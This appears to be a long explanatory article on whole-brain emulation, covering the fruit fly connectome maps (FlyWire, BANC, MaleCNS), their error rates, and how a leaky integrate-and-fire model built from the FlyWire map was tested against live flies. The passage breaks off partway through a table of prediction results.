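# Whole-brain emulation and the simulated fruit fly: what has been achieved and what it implies for AI

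## What is a connectome, and what would count as emulating a brain?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or contact points, through which they signal to one another. Whole-brain emulation is the attempt to use such a map and other measurements to build a computer model that works the way the original brain does. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, chiefly the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Researchers, companies and hobbyists now run these maps as computer programs, and some connect them to simulated bodies that walk, feed and clean themselves. Some want to understand how circuits produce behaviour, while others hope eventually to copy human minds.

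### Neurons, synapses and the table of connections

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. Many neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long that either happen in full or not at all. In the worm, however, only a few neurons seem to spike (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Others use voltages that rise and fall smoothly.

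At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition). The receiving neuron adds up these inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Neurons also communicate through gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts, and through neuromodulation. Neuromodulation is chemical signalling that changes how neurons and synapses respond, sometimes for hours.

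Sensory neurons turn light, touch or sugar into signals, and motor neurons make muscles contract. In the fly, the motor neurons of the legs and wings are in the nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord. The nerve cord has about 23,000 neurons, according to the 2024 overview *Mapping the fly nerve cord*, and descending neurons carry commands to it from the brain. A model of the fly's brain alone therefore does not include the motor neurons that move the legs and wings.

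For a modeller, a connectome is a table. Each row stands for a sending neuron, each column for a receiving one, and each entry gives the number of synapses between them, with a plus for excitation and a minus for inhibition. Electron microscopes show the synapses but capture little molecular information, so modellers have to infer the sign from the neurotransmitter that the sending cell probably releases. Here is an invented nervous system of three neurons:

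| From | To A (touch sensor) | To B (interneuron) | To C (motor neuron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose time runs in steps, and B and C each fire when their inputs from the previous step add up to 8 or more. A steady touch makes A fire at every step. One step after the touch begins, B receives +10 and C receives +20, so both fire. At the next step, C receives +20 from A and −15 from B. The total is 5, so C falls silent for as long as the touch lasts, having fired only once, at the start.

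The table doesn't specify the threshold, though. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 4 makes C fire at every step, so the same wiring gives a sustained response. A real connectome leaves out much more, because how strongly a neuron responds also depends on the receptors at each synapse and the ion channels in each cell, and electron microscopy shows little of either.

### Map, simulation, emulation

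A connectome is a map of the brain's connections. It becomes a simulation when researchers add thresholds, time constants and synaptic strengths, run the model, and compare some chosen outputs with those of the animal. An emulation must also mimic the brain's internal causal dynamics, under the definition Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They took the word from computing, where an emulator mimics a machine by reproducing its low-level functions, and used "simulation" for a model that mimics outward results.

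They gave a strict version in symbols. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as the system's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes models that have the wrong dynamics but an output function G that still produces matching outputs.

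If this standard is taken literally, no model of a brain could meet it for long. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original, and even three neurons can form a chaotic system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker criterion, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves in a way the original brain might have.

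Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

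Their definition requires a match to the brain's dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so what counts as an emulation depends on the level chosen. The survey's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by the same team, says a "minimal brain emulation" must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (model neurons without spatial extent) and run at the timescale of spikes. It does not require learning or neuromodulation. A model that meets these requirements is a candidate for emulation, but its accuracy is a separate question. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, written for general readers, team member Schons (2025) reserves "biologically faithful" for models that also include growing and pruned connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body.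 The two editions of the survey also define "whole brain" differently. One requires 90 per cent of the neurons, and the other requires 95 per cent of both neurons and brain volume.

Popular usage is looser still. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems announced a complete emulation in March 2026. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) presented the same model as a biological brain running in silicon. Readers of such claims can ask what level of detail the model represents and which measurements show that its internal dynamics match the fly's at that level.

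According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers who want to emulate a brain must be able to record the activity of neurons in a living animal, map the wiring of a dead one, and build a model that runs with a body in an environment. They use the recordings to set the parameters that the wiring leaves open, then use new recordings to check the result. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers who want both kinds of data from one animal must record its activity before they slice its brain. Such paired datasets are very rare.

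### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, took the existing idea of copying a brain into a computer and made it a research programme with stages and stated assumptions. The central assumption is that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole if they had a complete database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is still needed to decide which data are relevant.

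Whole-brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale physics affects larger-scale behavior only in ways that a simple rule can capture. A programmer can emulate an old computer from its logic operations and ignore the currents in its circuits because the computer has this separation. Turbulent fluid lacks it, since small eddies alter the large flow. If brains have scale separation at some level above the atom, a model can leave out the detail below that level. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

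They adapted a ladder of eleven levels on which the cut-off might lie:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Functional modules; brain regions and their connections |
| 3 | Average activity of populations of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing states of their synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and modulation, with each neuron divided into compartments |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
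| 7–9 | Also proteins, gene expression, and the states and positions of protein complexes |
| 10–11 | Single molecules; quantum interactions |

Most fly models in the news use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which belong to level 4. These simple units sum their inputs, lose charge over time and fire at a threshold. An informal poll at the workshop put the detail needed for emulation at levels 4 to 6, though two participants thought coarser models might do and two thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. These were informed guesses, and Zanichelli and colleagues still treated the question as open in 2025.

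The roadmap also ranks degrees of success. A parts list, a full scan and a database that joins them are milestones, but none of them counts as an emulation, so even a complete connectome is not an emulation on its own. A "functional" emulation produces basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states. The next level is a model with the species' full range of behaviour and learning, followed by a model that resembles one particular brain more than any other. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and personal identity as higher levels but set them aside.

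Their three capabilities were scanning, interpreting the scan, and simulating. They did not list recording a living brain separately because they expected researchers to learn to infer the functional properties of neurons and synapses largely from the scan. They therefore saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, which largely explains why recording now comes first on the list.

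### A fly cleans its antennae

When a fly has dust on its antennae, it sweeps its forelegs over its head. To reproduce this in a simulated body, a modeller needs an interface between the model brain and the body. The interface is a set of rules or a trained network that turns virtual dust into input to the right sensory neurons, and turns the firing of output neurons into leg movements. The model runs in a closed loop if the sweep removes the dust and this reduces the sensory input. Without that feedback, the modeller is only stimulating some neurons and recording the activity of others.

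Part of the behaviour may come from a stand-in, an engineered controller that supplies a function the connectome model does not produce. For example, a stored foreleg movement might play whenever one particular descending neuron fires. The wiring would then determine when the fly grooms, but not the movement itself, which an engineer would have chosen. Comparing the model with a null network helps show how much the wiring contributes. A null network is a copy of the connectome with some of the connections shuffled, perhaps so that every neuron keeps its number of partners but gets different ones. If the simulated fly cleans its antennae just as well with the shuffled network, the precise wiring was not responsible.

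### Four tests

The simplest test of a model is to compare its behaviour with the animal's. Schons describes a demanding version, the "embodied Turing test", in which an observer tries to distinguish the virtual animal's movements from a recording of the real animal. According to Schons, every existing brain model failed this test in October 2025.

Even a pass would be weak evidence of emulation, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, the three-neuron circuit, with its threshold of 8, could be changed so that B has no connection to C, and C instead stops responding after one spike and recovers only after ten steps without input. Under a steady touch, C fires exactly once in both versions, so watching the muscle would not distinguish them. Linssen and Koene (2025) similarly note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*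 that a statistical summary of recent days and a detailed simulation of the atmosphere may predict much the same weather. With a simulated fly, the interface or a stand-in may also have produced the lifelike part of the behaviour.

A second test compares activity inside the model with recordings that the modellers did not use to fit it. This test is harder to pass because thousands of cells have to match, not just six legs. But it also fails to distinguish the two circuits in the toy example, because A, B and C fire at exactly the same steps in both. Real recordings are also incomplete. Schons puts the best coverage at about 80 per cent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, half of those in the worm and 1 per cent of those in the fly, mostly at speeds too slow to resolve single spikes.

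Silencing B distinguishes the two circuits, because C then fires at every step in the original but still only once in the rival. Biologists can do the equivalent in living animals with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash switches them on or off. A model passes this third test if it predicts the effect of silencing or activating a cell. One correct prediction supports the model of that circuit but is only weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

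In the last test, the touch stops for two steps and then resumes, which is a new situation for both circuits. C fires again in the original circuit but stays silent in the rival, where it is still recovering. Linssen and Koene expect models built on real mechanisms to perform better under conditions they weren't fitted to. This is reasonable, but their paper assumes that whole-brain emulation is feasible, so evidence for the expectation has to come from experiments on actual models.

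How many of these tests a laboratory can run depends heavily on the size of the nervous system:

| Animal | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 3,000 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, brain | 140,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 |
| Mouse, brain | 70 million |
| Human, brain | 86 billion |

The figure for the larva comes from the connectome that Winding and colleagues published in 2023. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports the count for the adult's brain and nerve cord together, which is for the male fly mapped in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025). The other numbers come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons. The adult fly's brain has roughly 460 times as many neurons as the whole worm.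 A mouse brain has 500 times as many as the fly's, and a human brain has over 1,200 times as many as the mouse's.

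## Which nervous systems have been mapped, and how good are the maps?

The worm's nervous system was mapped first, in 1986, when researchers at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, reported the wiring of its 302 neurons. In 2019 Cook and colleagues published connectomes of both sexes. An adult fly has on the order of 100 million synaptic connections, compared with the worm's thousands, so researchers began with parts of the fly and with younger animals. In 2020 a team mapped about half of an adult female's brain, some 25,000 neurons. The brain of the fly larva followed in 2023, with 548,000 synapses according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*.

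Three large maps now cover the adult fly. The FlyWire consortium published a female's whole brain, without the nerve cord, in 2024. BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) comes from another female and was published in *Nature* in June 2026, in Bates, Phelps and colleagues' *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. MaleCNS, the male's central nervous system, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, in Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, after a preprint in October 2025. Both BANC and MaleCNS join the brain and cord through an intact neck. BANC was in print first, although an announcement from MRC LMB, one of MaleCNS's home institutions, presents MaleCNS as the first such map (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026).

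| Map | Coverage | Published | Neurons | Synapses between identified neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system | 1986, revised 2019 | 302 | Thousands |
| Fly larva | Brain | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| FlyWire | Adult female, brain | 2024 | About 140,000 | About 50 million |
| BANC | Adult female, brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | About 156,000 | About 42 million |
| MaleCNS | Adult male, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,700 | About 124 million |

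The synapse totals for BANC and MaleCNS come from *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026), a University of Groningen study that ran both maps as simulations. The male total is three times the female total mostly because the male map is more complete. The difference does not mean that male flies have three times as many synapses as females.

No vertebrate brain has reached the same stage. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, laboratories had imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish finely enough to see synapses, and software had traced the cells, but people were still correcting the results. In a September 2026 Google Research article, *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) still called the fully proofread zebrafish map "upcoming". Their team has released a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and structure from the same fish, a rare pairing that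 emulation needs. The mouse work they describe covers only part of the brain.

### From tissue to table

Any tissue lost during dissection is missing from the finished map. For BANC, Bates and colleagues removed a fly's brain and nerve cord in one piece within five minutes. They fixed the tissue overnight, soaked it in osmium, uranium and lead to make cell membranes stand out under an electron beam, and hardened it in resin. Before cutting it, they took an X-ray scan to look for obvious damage and check the neck. Even so, the specimen lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the fly's visual system, and the small ganglion behind the simple eyes on top of the head. That removed about 9,390 cells, most of them photoreceptors. Both antennal nerves were also damaged. Bates and colleagues write that the male map has the same gaps, though Berg and colleagues mention only that they could not reconstruct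 some photoreceptors at the edge of their volume.

The two teams sliced and imaged their samples differently. The BANC team cut 7,010 sections, each 45 to 50 nanometres thick, collected them on a long tape with a slot for each, and photographed them one at a time. They lost ten sections completely, nine because the supporting film tore, and parts of the images of another 30. No two of the ten were adjacent, which helps because a thin branch is much easier to follow across one missing section than across several. The team that mapped the male fly used an ion beam to shave the surface of the block and imaged each fresh face. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion volume elements, each a cube 8 nanometres wide. BANC's volume elements are finer within a section (4 nanometres) but 45 nanometres deep, more than twice the width of the gap between two neurons at a synapse (10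 to 20 nanometres).

Software then aligns the images and divides them into cells, a step called segmentation. For the male fly, the researchers used flood-filling networks, which start from a single point inside a cell and work outwards to find the rest of it. Segmentation goes wrong in two ways. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, so the synapses on the loose piece disappear from the neuron's row in the table. A merge fuses two neurons into one, which is worse for anyone tracing a circuit because it creates a false route between cells that never touched.

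Cell nuclei can be used to check whether a map is complete, because each neuron should have exactly one. Berg and colleagues found that 98.9 per cent of the 141,780 neuronal nuclei in the male belonged to a proofread neuron. Sensory neurons need a different check, because many have their cell bodies in the legs, wings or antennae and send only an axon into the mapped tissue. The BANC team went through the nerves by hand and confirmed that every axon entering through them belonged to a traced neuron. They did the same for every axon at both ends of the neck.

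Proofreading takes most of the human labour. For BANC, 155 people spent 38.6 person-years on it over about three and a half years. The male connectome took an estimated 44 person-years. If a working year is 2,000 hours, both figures come to roughly half an hour per neuron, which is low by historical standards. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the original worm project to around $100 in recent zebrafish work.

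Some proofreading is now automated. Berg and colleagues trained a model on their proofreaders' decisions and used it to attach about 200,000 loose fragments to neurons without human review, which saved an estimated four person-years. They set the model's threshold for an error rate of about 3 per cent, so about 6,000 of those attachments are probably wrong, but each fragment has few synapses, which limits the effect of each error.

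Another program detects synapses. To test it, experts marked every synapse in 16 tiny blocks of BANC without seeing the program's results. About 87 per cent of the synapses it reported were real, and it found 78 per cent of the real ones. The corresponding figures for the male are 82 and 81 per cent. Reviewers also sorted the BANC detections by size and judged only a tenth of the smallest to be real, so the team discarded the smallest detections.

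Errors spread evenly over the brain would do little damage to a model, but some of these errors are concentrated in particular cells. Kenyon cells, the neurons in which flies store memories of odours, have about 37 outgoing connections each in the BANC data that the paper analyses, compared with around 200 in the female brain that FlyWire mapped. A model of learning built on those BANC counts would start with connections more than five times too weak in the cells that matter most for learning. The BANC team has since released another set of synapses, detected by software trained on more of BANC's own images, with 259 million links instead of 218 million.

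The next step is cell typing, which sorts neurons into groups with the same shape and partners so that researchers can find the same cell in different flies. MaleCNS has about 11,700 types. Researchers matched 97.5 per cent of its neurons to a type in an earlier map, and in doing so revised the types of only about 4 per cent of FlyWire's neurons. When they had earlier matched FlyWire to the half-brain map of 2020, they revised over 44 per cent of the older map's types, so the catalogue seems to be becoming more stable. However, some of the agreement between maps comes from copying. The BANC team took most of its labels from earlier datasets, so a mistake in an old label can be repeated in a new map.

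The last step is to predict which transmitter each neuron releases, and from that whether its connections are excitatory or inhibitory. Bates and colleagues trained a neural network to predict one of eight transmitters from a block of tissue about 640 nanometres wide around each release site. They took the known transmitters of about 60,000 neurons from published experiments and held back a fifth of those neurons for testing.

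The transmitter predictions largely agree with earlier ones, but a single wrong entry can upset a simulation. BANC had no prediction for APL, a large neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells, although the curators had a verified label for GABA, an inhibitory transmitter. Muñoz Arias used a common rule that treats a neuron as excitatory unless most of its release sites are predicted to be inhibitory, so APL was treated as excitatory. With this error and one doubtful pathway in the smell system still in place, an odour set off self-sustaining activity in about 7,900 neurons. The rule also treated the PSI neurons, a pair in the escape circuit, as inhibitory because the software predicted that they release glutamate. In living flies, they excite the motor neurons of the flight muscles. Muñoz Arias was able to correct both errors by hand because biologists had already studied these particular cells,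 but most of the fly's neurons have not been studied in this way.

### Through the neck

A descending neuron has its cell body in the brain and its axon in the nerve cord. A map of the brain alone therefore loses the axon where the neck was cut, and a map of the cord alone shows the axon without its cell body or any known inputs. Until recently, researchers had to match the two halves by shape, using halves from different flies. They managed this for only a minority of the roughly 1,300 descending neurons and the roughly 1,800 ascending neurons, which run the other way. Even with MaleCNS, Berg and colleagues could not find about a third of the male's ascending neurons in the FlyWire brain, because their branches there are too small to recognise.

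Because the male fly's neck was kept intact, researchers can follow a path from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron within one animal. Greg Jefferis, one of the leaders of the male project, told HHMI Janelia that this lets them "get from eyes to legs in one go".

When a surface looms in front of a flying fly, for example, visual signals reach a descending neuron called DNp10, which was already known to drive landing. In BANC, DNp10 has connections that would excite the motor neurons that extend the lower leg and inhibit those that bend it. Touch sensors in the leg connect to an ascending neuron, AN06B002, which inhibits DNp10. If these connections work as they appear to, the fly extends its legs as the surface approaches and stops extending them on contact. The wiring only suggests this explanation, and researchers still need to test it by silencing AN06B002 in a real fly.

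Both maps also leave out the rest of the body, including the muscles, so the BANC team used recognisable neurons and published anatomy to work out which muscle or organ each outgoing neuron serves, as Business News This Week reported in June 2026. Many of these assignments are solid, but the map itself doesn't show them.

### Local control loops

Bates and colleagues used BANC to ask what drives the neurons that act on the body. Their term for these is effector neurons: motor neurons, hormone-releasing cells and the neurons that control internal organs. Tracing every route by eye is hopeless in a network with billions of pairs of neurons, so they devised a score for the influence of one neuron on another. They inject a steady signal s into the source and let each neuron's activity r be the weighted sum of its inputs. In outline, activity settles where

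r = Wr + s,  W_ij = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and dividing it by the sum gives the fraction of neuron i's input synapses that come from neuron j. The published score is the logarithm of the target's settled activity plus a constant.

The three-neuron circuit from the previous section shows how the score works. B gets all its input from A. C gets 20 of its 35 input synapses from A and the other 15 from B. A signal of 1 in A therefore produces 1 in B, and 20/35 + 15/35 = 1 in C. But B inhibits C, and in the working circuit it shuts C down after a single spike. The score has no sign, so it counts the route through B as adding to A's influence on C when that route works against it. Bates and colleagues make clear that the scores measure how closely two neurons are connected and are no substitute for experiments.

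On this measure, most groups of effector neurons receive their strongest influence from sensors in the same part of the body. For example, the motor neurons of the pharynx, which help the fly swallow, are influenced most by the sensory neurons of the pharynx. Since swallowing changes what those sensors detect, the two form a feedback loop. The team found similar loops in almost every body part they examined, including the legs and wings. Weaker, longer connections link the loops to one another. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence the pharynx and could slow feeding as the crop fills.

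Ascending and descending neurons provide many of these longer links. The team grouped them into clusters by their connections and linked most clusters to a behaviour such as walking, grooming or escape. Descending neurons (1,316) outnumber effector neurons (1,031), which fits poorly with the old view that the brain sends a few simple commands and the nerve cord works out the details. The mushroom body and the central complex, which deal with learning and navigation, have little influence on the effectors. Bates and colleagues suggest that these regions supervise some actions and are not needed for many others.

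The score may partly reflect distance rather than control, because it falls as the number of steps between two neurons grows. A region deep in the brain will therefore score low on muscles almost automatically. Rachel Wilson, one of the paper's senior authors, acknowledged in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* that the cognitive regions plainly have a big influence on behaviour, although their anatomical links to the circuits that move the body are weak and scattered. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist at the University of Arizona who took no part in the work, cautioned in the same article that the anatomy might not always predict the exact connectivity or the behaviour. According to the article, researchers have already documented mismatches between anatomical and functional connections in both flies and worms. In the paper's favour, earlier experiments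 that disrupted the two regions had limited and specific effects on behaviour, which is roughly what we would expect if those regions play a supervisory role.

The anatomical part of the finding is enough to matter for simulations. If the closest inputs to a leg's motor neurons come from sensors in that leg, through the nerve cord, then a model of the brain alone lacks both these loops and the motor neurons, and it needs substitutes for both before it can walk.

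### How complete is complete?

All three adult maps contain nearly every neuron in the tissue imaged, but a much smaller share of the connections. A connection is useful to a modeller only if the neurons at both ends are known, which is true of 41.9 per cent of the connections in FlyWire's map of the female brain, 40.1 per cent in MaleCNS and 18 per cent in BANC.

The difference in synapse counts between BANC and MaleCNS follows from these percentages. Software detected 312 million links in MaleCNS, and 40.1 per cent of them is 125 million. It detected 218 million in the BANC data that the paper analyses, and 18 per cent of them is 39 million.

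The maps identify the neurons that send signals more completely than those that receive them. In MaleCNS, 94 per cent of release sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 42 per cent of receiving sites do. For BANC the shares are 74 and 23 per cent. Release sites tend to lie on thick branches that are easy to follow, while receiving sites often lie on fine twigs that get separated from their neurons during segmentation. MaleCNS contains 84.6 million of these orphan fragments. Nearly all are tiny, but 5,329 have at least 100 synaptic partners, and the proofreaders could not work out where they belong.

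If twigs went missing at random, each neuron would keep roughly the right proportions among its partners, and a modeller could compensate by making every remaining synapse stronger. Muñoz Arias did something like this, using a weight per synapse about one and a half times as large in BANC as in MaleCNS. The approach has some support, because Bates and colleagues found that connections between matching cell types in BANC agreed closely with those in other maps after correcting for overall numbers. But the losses are uneven, which a single multiplier for the whole brain cannot correct. Berg and colleagues found that neurons in the central brain fall into two groups, and that those with outputs in the central complex, the antennal lobes or the mushroom bodies have more of their partners identified than the rest.

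Missing labels cause a different problem. BANC's left eye and left optic lobe are largely untyped, so a modeller can't tell which neurons there should receive which part of an image. When Muñoz Arias showed a rotating striped drum to simulated flies, the one with the male's wiring turned with the drum in both directions, but the one with BANC's wiring turned only to the right. Muñoz Arias attributed this to a gap in the data, though it could easily have been mistaken for a finding about female flies. Sources also differ on how many neurons are untyped. Bates and colleagues report types for 147,846 neurons, which would leave about 5 per cent without one, whereas Muñoz Arias counts a quarter of BANC's neurons as untyped.

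Papers differ on how many neurons BANC has because they count different things. Bates and colleagues count 155,916 neurons that people have fully or roughly proofread. Their total of 171,512 "accounted-for objects" adds fragments big enough to assign to a cell type, along with glia (supporting cells) and pieces of trachea, the fly's breathing tubes. Muñoz Arias removed the glia, trachea and fragments and was left with 155,858. A simulation that loads all 171,512 objects wrongly treats glia and pieces of trachea as neurons.

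Each of these maps shows one fly. The BANC fly had an unusually strong turning bias. In the team's Y-shaped maze, she turned right in 70 per cent of 582 choices, which put her at the 97th percentile for handedness among 1,095 flies. When BANC and MaleCNS differ, the cause may be sex, individual variation or the way each team reconstructed its map, and Muñoz Arias notes that two animals are too few to tell these causes apart. Berg and colleagues had somewhat more evidence for sex differences in the brain, because they could compare the male with two female datasets and require a male-only cell type to appear on both sides of his brain. These checks rule out many tracing errors, but they cannot show that another male would have the same cells. For the nerve cord, the team had no fully annotated female to compare him with.

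## How is a wiring diagram turned into a running model?

A connectome lacks the thresholds, time constants and synaptic strengths needed to run it as a model, so a modeller has to supply them. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* reported an early attempt in 2019, with 20,089 neurons whose connections were predicted by software from images of the cells. After FlyWire had mapped the actual synapses, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a spiking model, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Most later fly simulations in this field borrow its parameters.

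### One neuron, copied 127,400 times

Shiu and colleagues took the 127,400 neurons that proofreaders had finished in an early release of FlyWire and gave every one the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations. The neurons differ only in their connections. The weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w_ij = s_j × n_ij × 0.275 mV

where n_ij is the number of synapses and s_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The sign follows the majority of a neuron's release sites, with GABA and glutamate counted as inhibitory and every other transmitter, including dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, as excitatory.

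Two equations then describe each neuron, with v_i for its voltage and g_i for the input it is currently receiving:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T_m

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

When neuron j fires, g_i jumps by w_ij after a short delay. Neuron i's voltage then moves towards its resting value plus g_i, while g_i decays. If the voltage reaches the threshold, neuron i fires, its voltage returns to rest, g_i returns to zero, and input has no effect on the neuron for 2.2 milliseconds.

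| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage, V_rest | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, T_m | 20 ms (2 µF/cm² × 10 kΩ cm²) |
| Synaptic time constant, τ | 5 ms |
| Delay from spike to effect | 1.8 ms |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms |
| Weight per synapse | 0.275 mV |

### How many synapses does it take to fire a neuron?

Suppose a neuron is at rest and a single spike arrives through n excitatory synapses. Its input jumps to w = 0.275n and fades as w·e^(−t/5), with t in milliseconds. Solving the voltage equation gives the rise above rest:

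u(t) = (w/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The 3 comes from (T_m − τ)/τ = 15/5. The rise peaks when e^(3t/20) = 4, which is at t = (20/3) ln 4, or about 9.2 milliseconds. At that moment the two exponentials are 0.6300 and 0.1575, so the peak is (0.6300 − 0.1575)/3 = 0.1575 times w. In millivolts:

u_max = 0.1575 × 0.275 × n ≈ 0.0433n

The threshold is 7 mV above rest, and 7/0.0433 is 161.6. So 162 synapses have to act together to make a resting neuron fire.

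Very few connections are that large. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of BANC with 11.75 million connections and 35.7 million synapses, an average of three synapses per connection. One spike through three synapses raises the voltage by 0.13 mV. A model neuron therefore fires when many inputs converge on it or a few of them fire fast. At 100 spikes a second, each synapse adds an average of 0.275 × 100 × 0.005 ≈ 0.14 mV, so about 51 synapses can hold the neuron at threshold.

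All of this scales with the 0.275 mV, the only number that Shiu and colleagues did not take from earlier measurements or models. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 Hz (100 spikes a second) drove a feeding motor neuron to roughly 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes this as fitting by trial and error and classifies the approach as "YOLO sims".

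The synaptic weight depends on the map as well as the fly. Muñoz Arias reran the model on FlyWire and got nearly the same response from that motor neuron, 66.5 Hz compared with 67.0 Hz. But for each of the newer maps he chose the largest weight that kept activity from spreading indiscriminately, which was 0.18 mV for MaleCNS. At that weight, a resting neuron needs input from 247 synapses to fire instead of 162, presumably because the male map is more complete and each neuron in it has more inputs.

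### Feeding and grooming

Most fly behaviour depends on the nerve cord, which FlyWire does not include. Feeding is an exception, because both the taste neurons' endings and the motor neurons of the proboscis (the fly's extendable mouthpart) are in the brain. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, so Shiu and colleagues could stimulate the taste neurons in their model and measure MN9's response.

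They drove the sugar neurons with random spikes at 10 to 200 Hz and ran each experiment 30 times for one simulated second. Only 45 neurons in the whole brain responded at 10 Hz, and 455 responded at 200 Hz. MN9 fired in every run at 100 Hz. When they shuffled the weights across the brain, it fired in one run out of 100. This is an easy control to pass, because a shuffle on this scale destroys almost every kind of structure. They had also tuned the weight per synapse on MN9's response to sugar, so the evidence for the model comes from the other neurons and not from that response.

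To find out which of those mattered, they activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons alone, then silenced each one while the sugar neurons fired. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger the proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight drove MN9. Silencing three of five types that flies are known to need for the response cut MN9's firing in the model by more than a fifth.

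The researchers also made predictions and then tested them in live flies. In the largest test, they used red light to activate a single cell type in each fly line and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They could match 106 of these cell types to neurons in the map. The person scoring the flies did not know which line each fly came from.

Another prediction concerned taste neurons that carry a receptor called Ir94e. Earlier work suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model they inhibited MN9, but even strong activation did not cancel the response to strong sugar, whereas bitter taste did. In live flies, activating Ir94e neurons likewise reduced the number that extended the proboscis to weak sugar but did not abolish the response to strong sugar. Activating bitter neurons abolished both responses. This result is more persuasive than the recovery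 of known feeding neurons because nobody had built it into the model.

As a second test, the team simulated grooming without retuning the model. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae trigger the sweep of the forelegs through a few known cell types, and the model identified the same types. Two groups of these touch neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to an interneuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. In the model, only JO-CE strongly excited aBN1, although the synapse counts suggest that both groups would. Recordings from aBN1 in live flies showed the same result. A possible reason is that JO-F also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, since silencing those three in the simulation let JO-F drive it. This explanation was still untested in flies when the paper appeared, but the example shows that simulating a connectome can reveal effects that synapse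 counts alone do not.

### What 91 and 95 per cent measure

Two accuracy figures circulate for this model, 91 per cent and 95 per cent. The first is the paper's own summary. Experiments agreed with 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check.

The 106 cell types in the light-activation test make up most of that total, and for most of them the right answer was that nothing happens. With each type driven at 50 Hz, the results were:

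| | Proboscis lifted in live flies | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

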